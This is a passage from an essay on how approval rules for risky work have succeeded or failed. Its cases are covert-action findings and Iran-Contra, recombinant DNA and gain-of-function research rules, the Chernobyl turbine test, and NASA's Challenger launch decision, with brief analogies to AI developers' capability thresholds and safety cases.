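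That share is more defensible than it sounds, because the remaining projects were supposed to be cheap and low in risk, and a few senior officials meeting once a week could not have examined thousands of them properly. But the CIA decided which projects were low in risk, so if it underestimated a risk, the committee would never see the project and could not correct the mistake. Cost is also a poor guide to danger, since a small bribe to the wrong minister can cause a diplomatic crisis.

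The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 moved the decision to the President. The CIA could no longer spend money on operations abroad, other than those intended only to gather intelligence, until the President had found that each one was important to national security. Officials call this a "finding". Congress tied findings to spending, which gave CIA officers and lawyers a reason to ask for them. The requirement also made it harder for a President to claim that he had not known about an operation.

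The amendment applied only to the CIA and did not require findings to be in writing. A 1981 executive order extended the requirement for presidential approval to other agencies, but a President can change an executive order. A 1980 law also required the administration to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert actions in advance or, failing that, "in a timely fashion". The committees could object to an action but could not veto it.

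### The missile flight and the missing finding

In 1985, members of President Reagan's staff were trying to free American hostages in Lebanon by supplying weapons to Iran through Israel. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation, describes the November 1985 plan as a straight swap of American-made missiles for hostages. The negotiators believed it would free all the hostages by Thanksgiving. When the delivery ran into trouble, a White House aide, Oliver North, asked the CIA for help, and an airline that the agency secretly owned flew 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran.

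Reagan had not signed a finding for the CIA's part in the flight. Senate committee staff later concluded that the agency's participation had broken the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*. When the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the flight, he insisted on a finding, and the agency's lawyers drafted one that also covered what its officers had already done.

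John Poindexter, who had just become national security adviser, testified that Reagan signed the finding on 5 December, about ten days after the flight that took the missiles to Iran. Reagan said he did not recall doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). If Reagan had refused to sign, the missiles would still have been in Iran, and his staff and the CIA would have been left with an operation that nobody had lawfully approved. Retroactive approval protects the people who acted but gives the approver no control over what they do.

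Poindexter's office kept the signed original of the finding in a safe and, contrary to normal practice, gave the CIA no copy. McMahon knew of no other case in which this had happened. In November 1986, when the arms sales became public, Poindexter destroyed the original, which was the best evidence of what Reagan had known and approved, because he feared "significant political embarrassment" for the President. That month, Attorney General Edwin Meese told a meeting of senior officials that the 1985 shipment might have been illegal but that the President "didn't know".

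On 17 January 1986, Reagan signed another finding, authorising secret missile transfers to Iran. This time he approved the sales in writing before they took place, but he directed the CIA's director, William Casey, not to inform Congress. The intelligence committees did not learn of the finding until the affair broke in November. Meanwhile, Casey signed an agreement with the Senate Intelligence Committee on when the CIA had to report covert actions. Under the agreement, the CIA would tell the Committee in advance if an operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Casey did not mention that a finding for secret missile sales was already in force.

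In December 1986, Charles Cooper, a Justice Department lawyer, defended the delay. He argued that the law's requirement to notify Congress in a "timely fashion" left the President "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to do so.

The Independent Counsel's *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993) concluded that members of the administration had deliberately deceived Congress. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, and Elliott Abrams, a State Department official, pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, which is a different offence from running an operation without a finding. Abrams received two years' probation and 100 hours of community service, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned both men in 1992.

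### What the 1991 law changed

Congress repealed Hughes-Ryan in 1991 and replaced it with a broader rule. Bush had refused to sign an earlier bill, mainly because it counted any request to a foreign government to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. He feared this would inhibit diplomats in sensitive conversations, and Congress rewrote the passage.

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a finding must be in writing. It must name every agency that takes a significant part in the covert action and state whether outsiders will too. It cannot authorise anything that has already happened, or anything that would violate the Constitution or any statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action before the President has issued the finding, and this rule covers the White House staff as well as the CIA.

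The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explains that findings had to be written so that a subordinate could not later claim oral permission with only his own word as evidence. The Committee regarded the ban on retroactive findings as a restatement of existing law, which implies that the finding of December 1985 was invalid from the start. The Committee also said that staff may plan a covert action and collect information on whether it would work, but may take no step to carry it out until the President has approved it.

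In an emergency, when there is no time to write a finding, the law lets the President decide orally, provided that someone records the decision in writing at the time and the finding follows within 48 hours. The President must still decide before the operation starts, so this exception would have let Reagan approve the November flight by telephone but not authorise it retroactively ten days later.

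The rules on telling Congress are looser. Normally, the committees must receive the finding before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may restrict it to eight congressional leaders, or give no advance notice and explain why "in a timely fashion". Congress kept that phrase, but the Committee expressly rejected Cooper's broad interpretation of it. Bush had promised in a letter to give notice "within a few days" in such cases, and the Committee read the phrase to mean this. He also claimed that the Constitution might allow him to wait longer, and the Committee conceded that a statute could not settle that question.

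The largest remaining gap is the definition of covert action, which excludes "traditional" diplomatic, military and law-enforcement work, as well as activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Hughes-Ryan had exempted an operation only if intelligence was its sole purpose. The Committee said the looser wording merely reflected how officials already applied the law, and warned against designing operations to fit the exception. It added that the arms sales to Iran could not have passed as traditional diplomacy, despite some officials' claims. But the executive branch first decides which category an operation falls into. If it calls an operation military, the intelligence committees may have no finding to question.

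### Whether secret work can wait for a signature

Officials who want a free hand with secret operations argue mainly that an opportunity may pass before the paperwork is ready, and that each additional person who knows about a plan may leak it. Both arguments are reasonable. A hostage rescue can depend on a few hours, and a leak can get the hostages or their rescuers killed.

The Iran-Contra flight of November 1985 was urgent, but Reagan's staff had been discussing arms for hostages for months and could have asked for his decision before the CIA's aircraft took off. Time pressure therefore does not explain why they didn't. In January 1986, they obtained a written finding in advance, and the programme still went ahead. The 48-hour exception now covers cases in which there is no time to write a finding beforehand.

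Secrecy is a stronger reason to avoid telling Congress than to avoid asking the President. A finding requires only the signature of the President, who is entitled to know every government secret, and it need not name the foreign partners. Telling even eight legislators shares the secret with people the President did not choose and cannot dismiss. But the Committee wanted legislators' advice early because most major foreign policy decisions are debated publicly first, and for a covert action the advice of a few members of Congress has to replace that debate. The committees can't give any advice if they hear of the operation only minutes before it starts.

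It is hard to establish whether Presidents have obeyed the 1991 law, because findings are secret and outsiders cannot compare them with the operations that took place. Some evidence from the time of the reform is encouraging. Written findings and a ban on retroactive ones were already presidential policy when Congress put them into law, and Bush's objections to the earlier bill concerned other provisions. He also expected to be able to give Congress prior notice "in almost all instances", which is hard to reconcile with the view that covert action cannot work under a prior-notice rule. But he made this forecast while negotiating with Congress, and Poindexter had testified that he remembered one or two other retroactive findings from his time at the White House.

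Later changes to the statute suggest that notice to Congress remained the harder problem. In 2010, Congress left the ban on retroactive findings unchanged but required Presidents to report findings in writing and to give written reasons when they restricted access to the eight leaders. After 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all members of the intelligence committees or explain again why he can't. Congress also listed signs that a new step under an old finding may be significant enough to report, such as a serious risk to life or the need for wider powers.

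## Which experiments count: gene splicing, virus research and the Chernobyl test

Whoever writes an approval rule has to describe dangerous work before anyone has done it. They can name a material or method, which is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, or they can name a harmful result, which somebody then has to predict before the work starts. American biologists have worked under both kinds of rule since the 1970s, and have sometimes disagreed with their funders about whether the rules covered an experiment. At Chernobyl, engineers treated a test on a running nuclear reactor as electrical work, and the rules of the time did not require anyone outside the plant to approve it.

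### A moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources. In 1970, Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, proposed joining a monkey virus to a virus that infects bacteria and putting the result into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course the following year. Robert Pollack heard her there and worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. He telephoned Berg to dissuade him, and Berg dropped the experiment.

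By 1973, other researchers were splicing genes in bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists not to do certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safe practice. On the day the conference ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules.

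Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for the national commission that was considering human cloning in 1997, reports no known violation of the voluntary moratorium. A breach could have gone unnoticed, because a voluntary moratorium has no inspectors. Conditions were also unusually favourable to compliance. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments, and the scientists who had to stop work were largely the ones who had raised the alarm. They also came to see that a breach could lose them the public's trust.

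The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They specified what kind of laboratory each type of experiment needed and which plasmids (small rings of DNA that can carry a gene into bacteria) researchers could use. Researchers could not use a new plasmid for such work until the NIH had certified it, so in practice a list of materials determined when they needed approval. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, although private companies followed them voluntarily.

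### The insulin gene and the uncertified plasmid

In January 1977, the NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian genes. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to use a newer one, pBR322, which two researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory there had designed. It made cloning (copying a gene by growing it in bacteria) much easier. Its designers also expected it to be safer, because it was less likely to pass from one bacterium to another. The UCSF team was working around the clock to clone the rat insulin gene before at least two other groups, one of them at Harvard. The NIH's advisory committee met once a quarter.

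The committee met from 15 to 17 January and provisionally approved pBR322, but it wanted more data before the NIH's director certified the plasmid. Boyer telephoned his laboratory with news of the approval, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich later said he had not known that approval and certification were different. He told his department head, William Rutter, that he meant to start, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. The misunderstanding is believable, since even formal certifications often reached universities by telephone and the responsible NIH office called itself "desperately understaffed".

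The team had no such excuse for continuing its work after 4 February, when Ullrich and others learned at a meeting that the NIH had not certified the plasmid pBR322. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 1 March, an NIH official told Howard Goodman, who led the work with Rutter, that the plasmid was still uncertified. A day later, Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

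In mid-March, Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH. He later testified that he had handled the call so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The two men agreed that the team would destroy the clones. According to letters Rutter and Goodman exchanged that month, Ullrich did so on 5 March, but they later told the university's biosafety committee that it was 19 March. The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and the team said it had repeated the work with pMB9. Rutter and Goodman announced their success on 23 May without mentioning pBR322. The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, after tests had shown that it was among the safest plasmids available. According to Cook-Deegan, the forbidden experiments had been safer than the permitted ones.

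The university's biosafety chairman heard a rumour of the violation from a technician in May. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of it in September, from Nicholas Wade, a reporter for the journal *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. At a Senate hearing in November, Rutter said that no commercial interest had led the team to use pBR322, and that its patent application did not rest on that work. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

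A lawsuit over the patent later brought out the letters and laboratory notes. In December 1995, a federal judge found that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, had kept purified DNA from the clones, and had published data from the forbidden work as if they came from pMB9. He did not believe Rutter and Goodman's testimony that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA, and he found that Rutter had not been candid with the senators. Goodman had contacted the drug company Eli Lilly about the clone on 9 March. Six days later, after a call to the biotechnology firm Genentech, he noted: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge ruled the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that part of his decision in 1997 because it considered the choice of plasmid immaterial to the patent.

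A clearer rule might have prevented Ullrich's mistake in January. After 4 February, the team understood the rule but lacked a reason to stop. Nobody outside the laboratory was checking which plasmid it used, and a rival might clone the gene first.

Around the same time, the NIH was much harder on Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". An environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. His grants for this research were on hold for five months while Harvard and the NIH investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had always followed the safety rules, but that he had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about the state of his grants to hurry its approval. By comparison, the UCSF team had used a forbidden material and faced no penalty at the time.

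### Martin Cline's patients

In May 1979, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked for permission to treat sickle cell disease and similar disorders by putting healthy genes into patients' cells. The proposal needed review by two university bodies: a review board that protected human subjects, and a biosafety committee that applied the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were meant to stop hazardous organisms from spreading. At first each deferred to the other. Cline and his colleagues then decided to avoid the biosafety committee by cutting the DNA into fragments, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. In Cook-Deegan's judgement, this arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. If so, the guidelines gave doctors a reason to choose a worse design for their patients.

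The review board wanted outside experts to review the plan. Cline resisted, fearing that competitors would learn his ideas, and the board let him reject direct rivals. The four consultants it then chose all thought the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. The board rejected his proposal the day after the last treatment. Cline had promised the Israeli hospital and told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did, because he had no means of cutting it up abroad.

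American rules still applied to the work. The human-subject regulations covered researchers from any institution that had signed an agreement with the government, wherever they worked, and the DNA guidelines covered molecules made with federal money. After the Los Angeles Times broke the story in October, UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief (The Harvard Crimson, *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist*, 1980). He later resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money or for permission to do this kind of research.

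Cline said he had acted in the patients' interest. Cook-Deegan finds this hard to accept, since nobody had tested Cline's version of the procedure in animals, and a more promising treatment was already in trials. Both women later benefited from it. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy* records no clinical benefit from Cline's experiment and notes that he never fully reported the results.

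The two California cases differed in the researchers' conduct as well as in the severity of the response. Cline knew before he began that he had no approval, and he lied to his collaborators, his patients and an NIH ethicist. He also put patients at risk, whereas the insulin team endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan thinks Cline's offence would have seemed far less serious if he had broken only the DNA guidelines. He considers the punishment fair because it mainly damaged Cline's reputation, which Cline had probably meant the experiment to enhance.

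### Viruses that might become more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, so a rule for when virus research needs approval has to pick out the few dangerous experiments. American officials have tried to define these mainly by their results, and have changed the definition several times.

In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the respiratory tract. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted about twenty projects and later let roughly half of them continue. The rule depended on an experiment's expected result, and the people who know most about that are often the people who want to do the work. The same is true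 of the capability thresholds that AI developers use.

One grant shows how officials dealt with a doubtful case. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, was studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether the experiments it planned fell under the pause. They accepted EcoHealth's argument that the experiments did not, but added a condition. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent, the researchers had to stop and tell the NIH immediately. Nobody had to predict the result to apply this condition, but it relied on the researchers to report a result that could interrupt their own project.

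In October 2021, the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, and that its measurements did not show the kind of growth the condition described. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. Even a numerical trigger can lead to a dispute if the rule does not specify how and when to measure.

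The pause ended in December 2017, when the department introduced a review for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A project needed the department's review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen. The framework excluded unaltered natural viruses and did not treat surveillance or vaccine development as enhancement. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer to the department.

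By most counts, only three projects reached the department's review committee in the first five years. The trigger may have been too narrow, but it is also possible that few scientists proposed such work or that some redesigned their projects to avoid review. Outsiders could not tell, because they did not see the proposals that the funding agency had decided not to refer. In 2023, a federal advisory board recommended a wider definition and an end to the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

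By then, an experiment at Boston University had shown that whether a modified virus counted as more dangerous could depend on which virus it was compared with. In October 2022, researchers there reported that they had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the Covid virus with an early strain. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, which were of a type especially vulnerable to the virus. Omicron itself killed none, and the early strain killed all. Critics said the hybrid was more dangerous than Omicron, while the university said it was weaker than the early strain.

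The university also said its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that it had not needed to consult the NIH because no federal grant had directly paid for the experiment. An official at the NIH's infectious disease institute, which had supported the laboratory, said the researchers should have told the institute beforehand. Local approval could not replace federal review if the work qualified for it, but the parties disagreed on whether it did. Comparing the hybrid with both parent viruses before the work began would at least have shown that the case was doubtful.

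In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy for all federal agencies that fund such research. Scientists would assess their own projects, their institutions would check the assessment, and the projects with the greatest pandemic risk would go to the funding department for review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also stopped funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and told agencies to suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

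The order's definition covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work seeks or achieves one of several listed outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. Because the definition includes outcomes that researchers did not seek, a team cannot defend itself by saying that it had a different aim. But a scientist cannot ask in advance for approval of a result that nobody expects. The NIH asked its grant holders to search their own projects for work that met the definition. No replacement policy had appeared by the September 2025 deadline. An institution that misjudged a borderline project could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which gave it a strong reason to stop harmless work as well.

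### The turbine test at Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core. If a power station loses its outside supply, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off could power the pumps in the meantime. The plant should have tested this before the fourth reactor entered service in December 1983. Tests at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not settled the question, so the staff planned another for April 1986, just before a scheduled shutdown.

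After the accident, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the INSAG, wrote a first account based on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), electrical specialists rather than nuclear experts had initiated the test and supplied the procedures. People presumed that the test could not affect the reactor's safety, so they paid little attention to safety. The station's staff authorised the test without the "necessary formal approval" of its safety technology group.

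INSAG revised its account six years later in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7. The report includes the findings of a Soviet commission, which thought it wrong to treat the test as purely electrical. The test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the reactor's protection systems. In the commission's view, the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the state regulator should all have approved it. But the safety regulations in force in 1986 did not require the plant's managers to ask any of them.

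This shifts blame for the lack of outside review away from the managers, who had not bypassed a rule on outside approval because the trigger did not cover their test. The commission's finding concerns only organisations outside the plant, so it does not contradict the 1986 statement about the station's own safety group. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives a further version, in which the managers sent the plan to the regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as approval. If that is right, they asked for a review that the regulations did not require and went ahead without getting it.

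INSAG also withdrew some of its criticism of the staff. In 1986, it had called the disconnection of the emergency cooling system a violation, but its 1992 report accepts that the chief engineer had the power to authorise this step and had done so. Nuclear Engineering International likewise defends the disconnection as fully in line with the safety documents of the time. The commission was less sure, because one set of instructions required the system to be ready while another let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start. INSAG believed that the disconnection had not affected the accident, but criticised its length. The grid controller in Kiev had asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours without emergency cooling. The chief engineer had approved the disconnection for a test, and those eleven hours were not part of the test plan.

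The most consequential change came that night, when the operators ran the test at a reactor power of 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned minimum of 700. The power had fallen to about 30 megawatts during preparations, and they could raise it only to 200, with most of the control rods withdrawn from the core. INSAG claimed in 1986 that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but acknowledged in 1992 that no such ban had existed. The operators did depart from the test plan, though, and INSAG called their unapproved, on-the-spot changes the most reprehensible part of their conduct. It argued that when a plan fails, the staff should stop the test and have any change evaluated through a procedure prepared in advance.

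The test began at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April. About half a minute later, an operator pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons the commission could not establish. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods entered from their fully withdrawn position, they increased the nuclear reaction in the bottom of the core before they could reduce it. INSAG thought this was probably decisive in the surge that destroyed the reactor, but could not be certain what had started the surge.

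It is uncertain whether an outside review would have prevented the accident. INSAG thought that independent analysis would surely have exposed the design faults, and that formal approval of changes would have done much to avert the disaster. Yet the chief designer had known about the effect of the rods since 1983, when it appeared at a plant in Lithuania. He told other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. He might have approved the test in the same belief. The planned power level would also have given him no reason to consider 200 megawatts. The commission found nothing wrong with the basic idea of the test and thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts.

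### How wide to draw the line

A rule broad enough to cover the Chernobyl test, such as one requiring approval for any change to a safety system's power supply, would also have covered much routine maintenance. Reviewers who get too many harmless requests have less time for each, and sponsors learn to describe their work so that it falls outside the rule. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the recombinant DNA guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible, more scientists would have broken them. The possible hazards looked increasingly speculative, while the rewards for cloning a gene were large and immediate.

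A broad approval requirement can also move work out of the approver's reach. American regulations prohibited federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless an ethics board had reviewed it, but after 1980 the board no longer existed. Research continued in private clinics with money from fees and donations. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed that the government had lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices as a result.

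Narrow triggers are less burdensome and easier to obey, but they depend on the rule-makers having foreseen the danger. Cline could plan to avoid one by cutting up DNA, and Chernobyl's managers did not have to evade anything. A more exact definition may not help, because a precise description of current methods can miss later ones or cover the wrong ones. Cook-Deegan gives the example of a German law that made it a crime to make inheritable genetic changes in humans. The ban could cover a later technique for sparing children certain inherited diseases, although legislators had not had it in mind, and only parliament could change the law. The NIH's committee had said only that it would not "at present" consider such proposals, so it could change its position with an announcement.

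He therefore prefers a review process that covers a broad range of work and judges each case separately. The NIH's committee came close to this process after the Cline affair, when it began to review human gene therapy itself. It drew up more than a hundred questions for applicants, revised them several times and had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996. Gene therapy was new enough for a national committee to examine each proposal in public, but a committee could hardly do the same for every virus experiment or every job at a power station.

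For larger fields, the most workable rule is probably to require notice of many experiments but full approval for far fewer. Someone other than the sponsor would look briefly at each notice and decide which cases need a proper review. This would cause little delay if most notices were answered within a day or two, and it would leave a record of the cases let through, which the 2017 virus framework did not give outsiders. Changes to approved work would also need to trigger a check. At Chernobyl, that would have required the night shift to stop and ask when they could not get the reactor above 200 megawatts.

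## What evidence is required under a deadline: Challenger, submarines and Covid vaccines

Three months before the explosion at Chernobyl, NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. Everyone there accepted that the launch needed approval. Contractors certified their parts in writing, managers at successively higher levels reviewed them, and a final meeting took place the day before. The difficulty was deciding what to do with incomplete evidence only hours before the launch.

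After losing a submarine in 1963, the US Navy made its engineers prove that each boat was fit to dive. In 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how long to monitor trial volunteers before allowing a Covid vaccine, while thousands of people were dying every week.

### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, concluded in 1986 that a joint in the right booster had failed and that no other part of the shuttle had contributed to the accident.

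NASA had known for years that the backup might not work. Pressure inside a burning motor bent the joint and could open a gap too wide for the backup ring to fill. In December 1982, NASA therefore reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Its rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers said in interviews that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied it.

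The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but from 1984 boosters regularly came back with eroded ones. Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed in the laboratory, and the engineers declared the damage acceptable on the basis of that margin of about 5 per cent. Then, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Hot gas reached the secondary ring and began to erode it too.

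Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to believe that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that they were still within past experience. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had not realised that there was a constraint. He understood the term to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control.

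Mulloy had imposed the constraint, judged the evidence and granted the waivers himself. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but the investigators found no mention of this one, or of its waivers, in any readiness briefing. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joints, although the joints between segments, one of which failed and destroyed Challenger, had the less reliable backup seal.

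In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems in Marshall's tracking system, although its own task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The request had come from Marshall. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure, but the staff who ran the system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on file.

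### The night of 27 January 1986

NASA had planned to launch on 27 January, but crosswinds delayed it until the next morning. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, obtained a forecast of 22°F (−6°C) around dawn and 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and jet-black soot had blown past the primary seals.

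Thiokol's engineers in Utah had a plausible explanation for that soot. Cold rubber is stiffer, so it follows the metal more slowly when a joint opens. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In bench tests in 1985, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the moving metal. At 75°F, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

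At 8.45 that evening, the engineers began presenting their charts to NASA's managers by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president who signed the company's flight certificates, said he could not recommend a launch either.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' interpretation of the data. He also objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

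Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the Thiokol group took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice-president made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

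McDonald had spent the break urging the NASA managers beside him to delay the launch, and he continued after the call. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong.

None of this reached the people at the top of the launch chain. Around 11.30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his level. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had opposed a launch below 53°F. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen a document, signed by Kilminster, indicating that the cold would not matter. The Rogers Commission was surprised to discover that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference.

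### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

At an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were fit to fly, and NASA's managers looked for flaws in its argument. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the roles were reversed that night. Lund noticed the change only several days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the Rogers Commission.

Thiokol could not have proved this even though the engineers were right. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints on Challenger did not fail, so a prediction that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that the risk was higher. They had no flight data below 53°F. Whether that gap counted for or against the launch depended on who had to prove what, and under the usual burden of proof it would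 have been a reason to wait. The same choice about the burden of proof arises with the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write.

The engineers' case had weaknesses. Soot had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, the proposed limit was simply the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern. Mulloy could cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test device rather than an actual joint. A good reviewer would have asked many of the questions Mulloy and Hardy asked.

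A simple count would have answered some of them. That evening, the participants looked only at flights with O-ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, though they had had a year to do it since the coldest flight.

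NASA's list of launch conditions had no temperature limit for the joints. Agreeing on one months earlier would have prevented the argument. McDonald believed that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F, which would have ruled out the launch, but Mulloy replied that the 40°F minimum applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' limit.

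### Habit and haste

The air temperature at lift-off was 36°F, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first took the accident for a typical case of misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the investigators' report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers" who had ignored the danger to keep up production. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* sets out the theory behind this view, which is that managers under competitive pressure will break a rule if they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty.

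Both NASA and Thiokol were under pressure. NASA had promised routine, economical access to space and planned 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Rogers Commission, nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA's staff, and the agency had scheduled 15 for 1986. In July 1985, Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason claimed that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

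Vaughan then went through the archives and arrived at a different explanation, which *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) calls the "normalization of deviance". Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, analyse it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and record that conclusion. The next time they see such damage, they expect it, and only something worse needs explaining. Over several years, a group can come to accept a serious fault without anyone lying or deciding to gamble. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that apparent violations such as the waivers had followed NASA's own rules.

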